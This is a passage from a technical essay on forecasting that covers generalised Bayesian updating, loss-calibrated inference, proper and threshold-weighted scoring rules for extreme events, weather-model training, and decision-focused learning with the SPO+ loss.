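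Several incomplete models can be true at once. The driver can list "each room is red with probability 0.6" and "the bridge is open with probability 0.9" separately, and the forecast will converge to both. Together the two models amount to hypothesis C, so the driver doesn't have to list C itself.

If only the next observation matters, the repeated-bit example reduces to specialist experts. Incomplete models can also express claims that specialists can't, such as that the next number will be odd, and they cover forecasts of the distant future. But they are harder to use in practice. Kosoy's theorem has no rate of convergence, its proof shows that suitable prices exist without giving a usable way to compute them, and Kosoy does not address how much computation is needed. The specialists' method needs only one weight per expert.

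### Replacing the likelihood

It's also possible to keep hypotheses about everything and change how the update scores them. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that the following is a valid way to update beliefs about a parameter $\theta$, for any loss $\ell$:

$$\pi(\theta\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,\exp\left(-w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i)\right).$$

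Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $w$ sets how fast the data override it. Log loss with $w=1$ gives Bayes' rule. With other losses, the result is known as a generalised or Gibbs posterior. It is the belief distribution that minimises $w$ times the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. The posterior is the same whether the data arrive together or in batches.

If $\ell$ is the log loss on the bridge alone, with $w=1$, B leads A by 40 to one after ten days. B still leads on average if the loss also includes the wallpaper at less than about 18% of its full weight.

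Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, apply this to forecasting. Let $P_\theta^t$ be the forecast that parameters $\theta$ give at time $t$ for the next value $y_{t+1}$, and let $S$ be a score on which higher is better. The posterior probability of any set $E$ of forecasting models is

$$\Pi_w(E\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{\int_E \exp\left[w_nS_n(P_\theta)\right]d\Pi(P_\theta)}{\int_\Theta \exp\left[w_nS_n(P_\theta)\right]d\Pi(P_\theta)},\qquad S_n(P_\theta)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}S(P_\theta^t,y_{t+1}).$$

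Under regularity conditions, this posterior provably concentrates on the model in the class with the best expected score, whether or not the class contains the true model.

Their simulation used 2,500 artificial daily returns on a financial asset, with changing volatility and a longer tail of losses than of gains. The simplest model class, ARCH(1), forecasts each return with a bell curve whose width depends on the size of the previous day's move. A bell curve is symmetric, so no model in the class can match the true distribution. Starting from 500 returns, they forecast the other 2,000 one at a time, updating as they went. To focus on a tail, they used the censored likelihood score, which ignores how a forecast spreads its probability outside a chosen region. The table reverses the scores' signs, so lower is better.

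| What the update rewarded | Log loss on all returns | Loss on lowest 10% | Loss on highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returns (Bayes' rule) | 1.36 | 0.409 | 0.275 |
| Lowest 10% | 1.44 | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| Highest 10% | 3.01 | 1.416 | 0.240 |

Each update did best at what it rewarded, but focusing on the largest gains made the forecasts much worse overall. As the bottom row shows, it cut the loss on those gains by 0.035 but raised the loss on all returns by 1.65, so the forecasts gave the actual returns about a fifth of the probability density they had before. The forecasts worsened most for large negative returns. Returns should fall below a forecast's 10% level only 10% of the time, but 12% did after ordinary updating and 47% did after focusing on the largest gains. This is probably because a bell curve can match a short upper tail only by being too narrow or too far to the right to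 cover the long lower one.

The damage almost vanished with a third, more flexible class, a weighted mixture of two models. Log loss on all returns stayed at 1.29 or 1.30 whatever the update rewarded. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues attribute this to the mixture being closer to the truth. That may be right, but maximum likelihood had already fixed both component models, so an update could change only the weight between them and could not have moved the mixture very far.

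They also forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 share index and on an index of the US dollar, with 2,000 test days each. With ARCH(1), matching the update to the score improved every score for both series. For the worst 10% of S&P returns, the loss fell from 0.498 to 0.466. Switching to a better model, GARCH(1,1), reduced that loss more, to 0.425 even with ordinary updating. In this model, the width of the bell curve also depends on its own earlier width. Focusing lowered the loss only slightly further, to 0.421. With the mixture, focusing on the lower tail made the forecasts there very slightly worse for both series.

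The largest test covered 23,000 yearly series from the 2018 M4 forecasting competition. Each forecast interval's score was its width plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it, with lower scores being better. The model was exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent observations more weight. It had come fourth in the full competition when fitted by maximum likelihood. Focused updating reduced its average score from 34.9 to 34.0 and its median from 15.5 to 14.7.

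The focused method had a better median penalty than any of the competition's top four methods, and it had the best score of the five on 5,823 series, more than any other. But its average penalty ranked fourth, well behind the competition winner's 23.9. It failed badly on some series, with a penalty above 340 on the worst 1%, compared with 183 for the winner. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and rewarding the right score evidently couldn't make up for what exponential smoothing alone couldn't describe.

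### When the posterior is only approximate

So far the posterior $p$ has been exact, but most realistic models make it impossible to compute exactly. Practitioners instead use the best approximation $q$ from a manageable family, such as bell curves. This brings back the capacity problem, now in describing the forecaster's own beliefs. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates it with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain.

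To put numbers on their example, suppose the posterior gives 95% to a bell curve centred on 300 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and 5% to another centred on 400 with a standard deviation of 5. The plant melts down above 380 degrees. If a meltdown is 100 times as bad as shutting the plant off, the operator should shut it off when the chance of a meltdown exceeds 1%. Under the posterior, that chance is 5%. The single bell curve that minimises $KL(p,q)$ has the posterior's mean and variance, and gives a chance below 0.1%. Minimising $KL(q,p)$, a common alternative, gives a curve over the main hump and a chance of practically zero. Both are below the 1% threshold, so an operator using either curve would keep the plant running.

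Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose to judge $q$ by the decision it leads to:

$$d_L(p,q)=R_p(h_q)-R_p(h_p),$$

where $h_q$ is the best action according to $q$, and $R_p$ is an action's expected loss under the exact posterior. This is regret with the posterior in place of the true distribution. If the action is to report a probability density and the loss is log loss, $d_L$ equals $KL(p,q)$, so the usual criterion is the right one for someone whose task is to describe the posterior. For the operator, any bell curve that leads to a shutdown is perfect, including one centred on 390 degrees.

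The method alternates between choosing the best decision under $q$ and refitting $q$ to a version of the posterior that gives more weight to states where that decision works out well. The tests used artificial classification problems with 15 data points each, in 15 combinations of error costs and test ranges. The starting point was the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve at the posterior's peak. Calibrating it to the costs lowered the expected loss in nine combinations, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four.

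Expectation propagation, a more accurate approximation that ignores costs, beat the calibrated method in all 15. With the most lopsided costs and test points from the same range as the training points, Laplace scored 0.1891, or 0.1890 after calibration, and expectation propagation scored 0.0033, on a scale from 0 for the best possible decision rule to 1 for the worst. Here, using a better general approximation improved decisions far more than calibrating for costs did. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) develops a method that combines the two.

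### The price of a custom posterior

In Bayes' rule, probability theory determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior. With any loss other than log loss, the scale factor $w$ has to set that weight, and a loss has no natural units. Measuring it in cents instead of dollars multiplies the exponent by 100. If the driver updates on the bridge alone, the odds for B over A after ten days are 40 to one with $w=1$, but only 1.4 to one with $w=0.1$ and about $10^{16}$ to one with $w=10$.

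Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose $w$, including balancing the expected losses from the prior and the data, or making the posterior's intervals contain the right value as often as they should. For one of their scores, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues chose $w$ so that beliefs would change about as fast as under Bayes' rule. They also proved that any $w_n$ that converges to a positive constant leads to the same forecasts in the limit.

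*Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to neural networks and other models with many parameters. It reports that $w$ has little effect on predictions once the sample is reasonably large, and it uses $w=1$. Choosing $w$ remains a problem in small samples. With $w=0.1$, the driver needs about 30 days instead of three to start using the bridge.

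A second objection is that a Gibbs posterior no longer measures how likely each hypothesis is to be true. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that the posterior keeps a probabilistic meaning only if the loss is properly calibrated against the prior. The usual reply is that an ordinary posterior also lacks the standard meaning when every hypothesis is false. This seems right as far as it goes, since the 14 million to one in favour of A certainly wasn't the odds that A was true.

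Intervals for the parameters can still mislead anyone who reads them in the ordinary way. Frazier and colleagues set that problem aside because they care only about predictions. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) offers a compromise by applying the generalised update to a separate module that makes the decisions, so the beliefs about the model's parameters don't have to change with the loss.

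The most serious practical drawback is that the posterior suits only one user. The forecasts that focused on large gains would have served someone worried about large losses badly. The bell curve centred on 390 degrees is fine for today's decision about the plant but would be a terrible starting point for tomorrow's readings. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, avoid part of this problem by adjusting the forecasts for each user after inference, whatever algorithm produced them. Different users can then share one approximate posterior.

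One forecaster can nearly match the best expert on each of several scores at once. Chernov and Vovk prove that a learner with $N$ experts and $M$ scores can keep its total loss on each score from exceeding any expert's by more than $\ln(MN)/\eta$, where $\eta$ depends on the score. Scoring by squared error as well as log loss raises the limit on extra log loss by only 0.7 nats. Because the guarantee is relative to the experts, it doesn't ensure good forecasts of a tail that none of them forecasts well. It also requires scores that are proper and meet a curvature condition. The loss from a yes-or-no decision, which jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold, doesn't meet that condition.

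## Scoring rules restricted to outcomes that matter

The obvious way to focus a score on an important event is to judge forecasts only on the days when the event happened. This rewards bad forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood tomorrow is 0.1 and reports a probability $q$. With log loss on every day, the expected loss is

$$-0.1\ln q-0.9\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.1$. If only flood days count, the second term disappears and the best report is $q=1$. The forecaster should then announce a flood every day, because nobody counts the false alarms.

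Let $S(F,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting the distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$. The score is proper if a forecaster who believes $G$ can't expect to do better than by reporting $G$:

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every }F.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting anything other than the forecaster's true belief gives a worse expected score. Log loss is strictly proper, but it isn't even proper when computed only on flood days.

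Milder reweighting fails in the same way. Multiply a proper score $S_0$ by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the true density is $g$, the expected penalty is $\int w(y)g(y)S_0(F,y)\,dy$, which is a constant times the expected score under a density proportional to $wg$. Since $S_0$ is proper, the best report is that density,

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)g(y)}{\int w(z)g(z)\,dz},$$

and not $g$, as Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011. If flood days count ten times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes 10% should report $1/(1+0.9)$, or 53%.

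### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and pointed out that public debate about forecasts usually starts after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, for example, a court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public. The scientists later won their appeal.

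The simulation splits each outcome into a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and the size of the noise. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, highest 5% | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% |
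|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, because high outcomes here are mostly luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average and the extremist's is too high by 1.17. If the predictable part is large enough relative to the noise, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases.

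The same reversal appears in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility drift over time had a log loss of 0.833 for growth in the current quarter, against 1.044 for a simpler model with constant volatility. But in the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the drifting model did worse, with a loss of 2.016 against 1.626. When judged only on quarters of high inflation, all four models in the comparison also seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

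Selecting cases by the forecast is safe because the forecaster didn't know the outcome when making the forecast. For example, one can check how often floods followed forecasts above 50%.

### Proper scores for a region

A proper alternative has to score forecasts on every day, including days without a flood. The river example below compares several alternatives. Tomorrow's level will be 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres, with true probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and anything above 2 metres is a flood. The weight $w$ is 1 for floods and 0 otherwise.

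Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two scores in 2011. The conditional likelihood score is

$$\mathrm{CL}(F,y)=-w(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{\int w(z)f(z)\,dz}.$$

It rescales the forecast so that the flood probabilities add up to one, then takes the log loss if a flood happens. It therefore tests the predicted severity of floods but not their predicted frequency. The censored likelihood score tests both:

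$$\mathrm{CSL}(F,y)=w(y)\log\frac{1}{f(y)}+(1-w(y))\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha=\int w(z)f(z)\,dz$ is the forecast probability of a flood. On a day without a flood, the penalty depends only on the total forecast probability of no flood. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues used this score to update beliefs.

Weather forecasters more often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With $F(z)$ as the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$,

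$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb 1\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz,$$

where $\mathbb 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand, $B_z(F,y)$ for short, is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability, for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome stays at or below $z$. The CRPS adds up these errors over all thresholds. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. The true river forecast scores $0.4^2+0.1^2+0.02^2=0.17$ metres if the level is 1 metre and $0.6^2+0.9^2+0.98^2=2.13$ if it is 4.

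Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted version puts the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcome:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,B_z(F,y)\,dz.$$

The weighted score stays proper because it is a sum of Brier scores, each of which is proper, with weights that don't depend on the outcome. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of users whose decisions depend on temperatures above 40°C, for whom $w(z)$ would be 1 above 40 and 0 below.

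Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, give a recipe that works for any proper score $S$. Let $f_w$ be the forecast density multiplied by $w$ and rescaled to total one, and let $\alpha$ again be the forecast probability of the region. Take any strictly proper score $s$ for a yes-or-no event and use

$$w(y)\,S(f_w,y)+w(y)\,s(\alpha,1)+(1-w(y))\,s(\alpha,0).$$

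The first term scores the shape of the forecast inside the region, and the rest scores the probability it assigns to that region. Using log loss for both $S$ and $s$ gives the censored likelihood score. The last column of the table uses the CRPS for $S$ and the Brier score for $s$.

| Forecast for 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres | Log loss, all days | Log loss, flood days only | CL | CSL | twCRPS | CRPS + Brier |
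|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (60, 30, 8, 2%) | 0.948 | 2.80 | 0.050 | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.106 |
| Alarmist (33, 17, 40, 10%) | 1.316 | 1.19 | 0.050 | 0.743 | 0.276 | 0.266 |
| Wrong severity (60, 30, 2, 8%) | 1.031 | 3.63 | 0.133 | 0.458 | 0.113 | 0.142 |
| Wrong below flood level (30, 60, 8, 2%) | 1.156 | 2.80 | 0.050 | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.106 |

These are expected penalties. The alarmist forecast, which makes floods five times too likely, beats the true forecast when only flood days are scored. It loses on every proper score except the conditional likelihood, where the two tie. The scores also differ in how heavily they penalise an error. The threshold-weighted CRPS barely penalises the forecast that mixes up moderate and severe floods, because a water level of 4 metres is rare and only one metre above 3.

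A scoring rule can easily lose propriety by accident. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) prints a version of the recipe that includes the Brier term only when the event doesn't happen. As written, it would reward a forecaster for calling the event almost impossible. For rare events, the paper recommends the threshold-weighted CRPS instead. Many weather forecasts are ensembles (collections of simulated outcomes), and if no member of an ensemble exceeds the threshold, there is nothing to rescale.

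### What the restriction gives up

In the table, the forecast that is wrong below flood level gets the same penalty as the truth on all four proper regional scores. These scores are proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster can report anything outside the region without penalty as long as the total probability there is right. With the conditional likelihood, even the total can be wrong. Holzmann and Klar call a score "strictly locally proper" if a forecast must be right inside the region to get the best expected score. The censored likelihood score meets that standard, and so does the threshold-weighted CRPS when the region is everything above a threshold.

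Giving zero weight to outcomes outside the range of interest may be harmless for comparing finished forecasts, but in training it can leave the parameters undetermined. A common fix is to give those outcomes a small positive weight, which makes the score strictly proper again if the unweighted score was.

Lerch and colleagues doubt that regional scores help much even in comparing forecasts. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them compares the likelihoods they assign to all the data. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing. Comparing ordinary log losses comes close to that test, and dropping part of the data can only weaken the comparison.

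They also simulated comparisons between two wrong forecasts that differed only above zero, using 100 observations in each comparison. When the true distribution had a heavy upper tail, regional scores with a high threshold tended to be better for the forecast with the lighter tail, even though it was the worse forecast. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave the region less probability scores better. An event with a true chance of 0.1% has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 observations, and in that case a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of 0.1%.

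Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations left out the case regional scores are meant for, where one forecast is better inside the region and worse outside it. In the river table, for example, the forecast with the wrong flood severity has a lower ordinary log loss (1.031) than the one that is wrong only below flood level (1.156), although someone who cares only about floods should prefer the latter. Holzmann and Klar also derive optimal tests for hypotheses that specify the forecast only inside the region, and these tests compare censored likelihood scores.

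Both sides seem right about their own question. Evaluators should use all the data to find out which forecast is true, but they should ignore what a flood planner would ignore if they want to know which forecast serves that planner. In that case, the threshold should still be low enough for the sample to include some floods.

No average score can determine how a distribution behaves far beyond the data, because mixing in a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution completely changes the far tail but hardly changes the expected score. In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) respond that the same kind of mixing can give a distribution any variance, so the problem isn't specific to extremes. They also argue that the user of the forecasts should choose the weight, since a forecaster could choose one that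 favors their own forecast.

### Log loss as an average over decisions

The threshold-weighted CRPS lets the user choose which outcomes matter. For a yes-or-no event there is a further choice, because different users act at different probabilities. Suppose that protecting against an event that doesn't happen costs $c$, and failing to protect against one that does costs $1-c$. Any choice between two actions takes this form after subtracting unavoidable losses and rescaling, provided each action is the better one in one of the two cases. Protection is worthwhile when the probability exceeds $c$, so someone who acts on a forecast $q$ loses

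$$S_c(q,1)=(1-c)\,\mathbb 1\{q\le c\},\qquad S_c(q,0)=c\,\mathbb 1\{q>c\},$$

where the second argument is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. This is a proper score, but it can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of $c$.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know which decision will come up. Let $m(c)$ be the weight on decisions with threshold $c$, combining how likely they are and how much is at stake. The total loss is

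$$S(q,1)=\int_q^1(1-c)\,m(c)\,dc,\qquad S(q,0)=\int_0^q c\,m(c)\,dc.$$

*A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds this formula step by step from a decision about an umbrella. With $m(c)=\frac{1}{c(1-c)}$, the integrals are $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$, which is log loss. With $m(c)=2$, they are $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, which is the Brier score.

Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. For a smooth score the argument is short. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is $p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0)$. A proper score makes this lowest at $q=p$ for every $p$, so its slope there must be zero:

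$$q\,S'(q,1)+(1-q)\,S'(q,0)=0.$$

Define $m(q)=S'(q,0)/q$. The equation then gives $S'(q,1)=-(1-q)\,m(q)$, and integrating the two slopes gives the formulas above, up to constants. If we substitute the two slopes into the expected penalty, its slope is $(q-p)\,m(q)$. For $q=p$ to be a minimum and not a maximum, $m$ can't be negative.

Integrating that slope from $p$ to $q$ gives the expected extra penalty for reporting $q$:

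$$\left|\int_p^q |c-p|\,m(c)\,dc\right|.$$

Here $|c-p|$ is the regret of a user whose threshold $c$ lies between the forecast and the truth. Every other user takes the right action and has no regret. A proper score is therefore a weighted average of regrets, up to the scale of the weights, and for log loss that average is the KL divergence. In the umbrella problem, forecasting 95% when the true chance was 70% did no harm, but it would have harmed anyone with a threshold between 70% and 95%.

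*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the identity numerically for several rules that combine forecasts. In one simulated setting, the log-loss gap between simple averaging and an ideal forecaster and the weighted area between their cost curves were both 0.0891 bits per round.

Log loss thus stands for a particular mix of decisions, one that emphasises probabilities near 0 and 1. Multiplying the two costs by the weight shows what it assumes:

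| Threshold | False alarm, log loss | Miss, log loss | False alarm, Brier | Miss, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Under log loss, the penalty for a miss grows without limit as the threshold falls, as if the user faced ever rarer and larger disasters, and guarding against each one always meant a loss of about 1. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a miss never exceeds 2. The two scores can therefore rank the same two errors differently. Reporting 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds 0.036 nats of log loss, while reporting 40% when the truth is 50% adds 0.020. The extra Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the second error is about a hundred times worse by that score.

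Levinstein thinks log loss comes closer to capturing what matters when estimating the chance that one's house burns down, since 1% and 0.01% justify very different insurance. The fit is imperfect even there, because log loss also separates one in a million from one in ten million, which lead to the same decisions. For rain, he would put more weight on middling probabilities. He also notes that a score for many propositions should give more weight to those one is likely to act on, such as whether it will rain, than to whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. Log loss on every observation doesn't weight propositions by how likely anyone is to act on them.

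Medical researchers have used the same representation to choose scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) fixes the relative harm of the two errors and averages over how common the condition might be, because a hospital may know the relative harm better than it knows how common the condition is.

### Training weather models for extremes

The weights can matter a great deal in weather forecasting because the models are misspecified and extremes are rare. With a well-specified model class and enough data, training with any strictly proper score would recover the true distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested the effect of the weights on three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on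 the following 15 months. They defined extremes as winds above 12.5 metres per second, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations.

A forecast is calibrated in the tail if extremes happen as often as it predicts and, when they do, their severity matches the predicted distribution. Wessel and colleagues trained three models to correct the output of a physics-based forecasting system: a linear model, a neural network that outputs a bell curve cut off at zero, and a neural network that generates samples without assuming a particular curve. When trained on the CRPS alone, the linear model was well calibrated overall but predicted too few very strong winds, and the more flexible neural networks didn't solve the problem.

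The remedy closest to the scores above is to minimise

$$\mathrm{CRPS}+\gamma\,\mathrm{twCRPS},$$

which is the same as giving thresholds above 12.5 a weight of $1+\gamma$ and all others a weight of 1. The other remedy adds $\gamma$ times a direct measure of tail miscalibration. The table gives the change from training on the CRPS alone, with $\gamma=5$ and positive numbers for improvements. For the two neural networks, the figures compare averages over 100 training runs.

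| Model | Added term | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | twCRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |
| Neural, bell curve | twCRPS | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Neural, bell curve | Tail miscalibration | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural, samples | twCRPS | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |
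| Neural, samples | Tail miscalibration | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | +57% |

Adding the weighted score removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and reduced overall accuracy by at most 0.15%. Accuracy in the tail, as measured by the threshold-weighted CRPS, improved by less than half a percent. The predicted probabilities of strong winds became more reliable, but the forecasts were not much better at predicting when strong winds would occur. The direct penalty involves a larger trade-off because it rewards calibration regardless of how informative the forecasts are. The 187% figure makes the change look larger than it is, since the linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with.

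The 100 runs also differed from one another. Runs of the bell-curve network that differed only in their random starting points and training order had almost the same CRPS, but some were well calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. CRPS barely reflects this difference, so whether a model gets the tail right is largely a matter of luck. Either added term made the runs much more alike.

The trade-off can be harsher. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) trained models on a weighted CRPS to forecast Dutch winds two days ahead. Their linear models forecast extremes better but ordinary winds clearly worse, even with tuned weights. Changing the family of probability distributions made no significant difference.

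Some developers weight the errors directly. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a regional AI weather model whose squared-error loss counts up to three times as much for very unusual rainfall and radar echoes. This improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong echoes, but stronger weighting could make the predicted distribution less realistic. In theory, this distortion is expected if the weights depend on the observed weather. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 50 millimetres of rain and otherwise none. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 millimetres, but it rises to 12.5 millimetres if errors on wet days count three times as much.

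Comparisons using squared error also favour AI models trained to minimise it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore converts each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, using the past relation between forecasts and outcomes, before applying the threshold-weighted CRPS. The resulting score measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes. It can't show whether the original forecasts were systematically too low in storms, because the conversion corrects such errors first.

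## Decision-focused learning in operations research

A weighted score suits a user who knows in advance which outcomes or thresholds matter. In a planning problem, how much one prediction matters often depends on the others. For example, on a square grid of roads with five junctions to a side, a driver who only goes north or east has 70 routes between opposite corners. An error in the predicted travel time for one stretch of road matters only if it changes which route looks fastest. Operations researchers, who study such planning problems, deal with this by making the planning step part of the training objective.

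### From features to costs

In route planning, the model turns features $x$, such as the weather and the time of day, into a list of predicted costs $\hat c$, one for each stretch of road, and a solver finds the cheapest route. If the list $w$ has a 1 for every stretch on the route and a 0 for every other, the total cost of the route is $c^\top w$, the sum of the costs along it. The solver's choice is

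$$w^*(\hat c)=\arg\min_{w\in S}\ \hat c^\top w,$$

where $S$ is the set of feasible decisions. The driver pays the true costs $c$ of the chosen route, not the predicted ones. Elmachtoub and Grigas define the decision loss, or SPO loss (for "smart predict, then optimize"), as the extra cost compared with a driver who knew the true costs in advance:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

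Suppose a driver must choose between two roads with true costs of 1 and 0.9. The prediction (1, 1.05) has a squared error of only 0.0225, but it leads the driver to take the first road, for a decision loss of 0.1. The prediction (5, 1) has a squared error of 16.01 but a decision loss of 0, because the second road still has the lower predicted cost.

This loss is stricter than the regret used so far, which compares an action with the best one in expectation. If the second road costs 0.5 or 1.3 with equal probability, a driver who knows the odds always takes it, at an average cost of 0.9. When it costs 1.3, the first road would have been cheaper by 0.3, so the average SPO loss is 0.15. Liu shows that this unavoidable loss doesn't affect the ranking of predictions. The additional expected loss from any other prediction is exactly its decision loss measured against the average costs.

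When a model's predictions make several decisions look equally good, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate the loss from the one that turns out worst. If they used the best one instead, a model that predicted zero for every road would have no loss, because all routes would tie.

### Why the loss has no slope

Every prediction for the two roads is a point in a plane, and the line where the predicted costs are equal divides the plane in two. The point (5, 1) is on the same side of this line as the true costs despite being far from them, whereas (1, 1.05) is close to them but on the other side.

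Larger problems have the same geometry. When the objective and the constraints are linear, the feasible decisions form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is optimal. Liu describes how the space of possible costs divides into cones, one for each corner. All predictions within a cone lead to the same decision. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number keeps the prediction in the same cone, so training on decisions doesn't determine the scale of the predictions.

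The decision loss is constant within each cone and jumps only at the boundaries. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient methods with no indication of how to adjust the parameters. For example, lowering the second road's predicted cost from 1.05 to 1.01 doesn't change the loss, but lowering it to 0.99 reduces the loss to zero.

The bound on regret from KL divergence has a counterpart here, which Liu gives as

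$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c,c)\ \le\ \|\hat c-c\|\ \|w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c)\|.$$

For the prediction (1, 1.05) the bound is $0.15\times\sqrt2=0.21$, about twice the actual loss.

Some methods do not use gradients. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) describes decision trees that choose their splits by decision loss, and exact searches over linear predictors. An exact search soon becomes impractical, because yes-or-no classification is a special case of the problem, and minimising classification errors can already be intractable. Most researchers have instead changed the loss or smoothed the solver.

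### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the SPO loss with an upper bound that has useful slopes. Let $z(\hat c)$ be the lowest predicted cost of any feasible decision. They derive the bound in three steps:

1. Every decision that is optimal under $\hat c$ has the same predicted cost, $z(\hat c)$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times a decision's predicted cost and adding back $\alpha z(\hat c)$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged. They then take the maximum over all feasible decisions, not only the optimal ones, which can only raise the result. With the best choice of $\alpha$, it doesn't raise it at all.
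2. They fix $\alpha$ at 2.
3. They replace $z(\hat c)$ with $\hat c^\top w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best.

The result is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\left\{c^\top w-2\hat c^\top w\right\}+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

For the prediction (1, 1.05), the expression in braces is $1-2=-1$ for the first road and $0.9-2.1=-1.2$ for the second. The larger value is $-1$, so the loss is $-1+2.1-0.9=0.2$. Half of this loss comes from the last step. For the prediction (5, 1), the loss is $-1.1+2-0.9=0$.

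With these two roads, the formula reduces to $\max(0,\,0.1-2\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the first road's predicted cost minus the second's. The loss is zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap of 0.1. A prediction that gets the order right by less than that still has a small loss, so training pushes it further from the point where the order flips. Support vector machines, a standard classification method, use the same idea, called hinge loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is exactly the hinge loss when the decision is a yes-or-no classification.

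SPO+ is convex in the prediction, and a direction of steepest increase comes from one call to the solver:

$$2\left(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\right).$$

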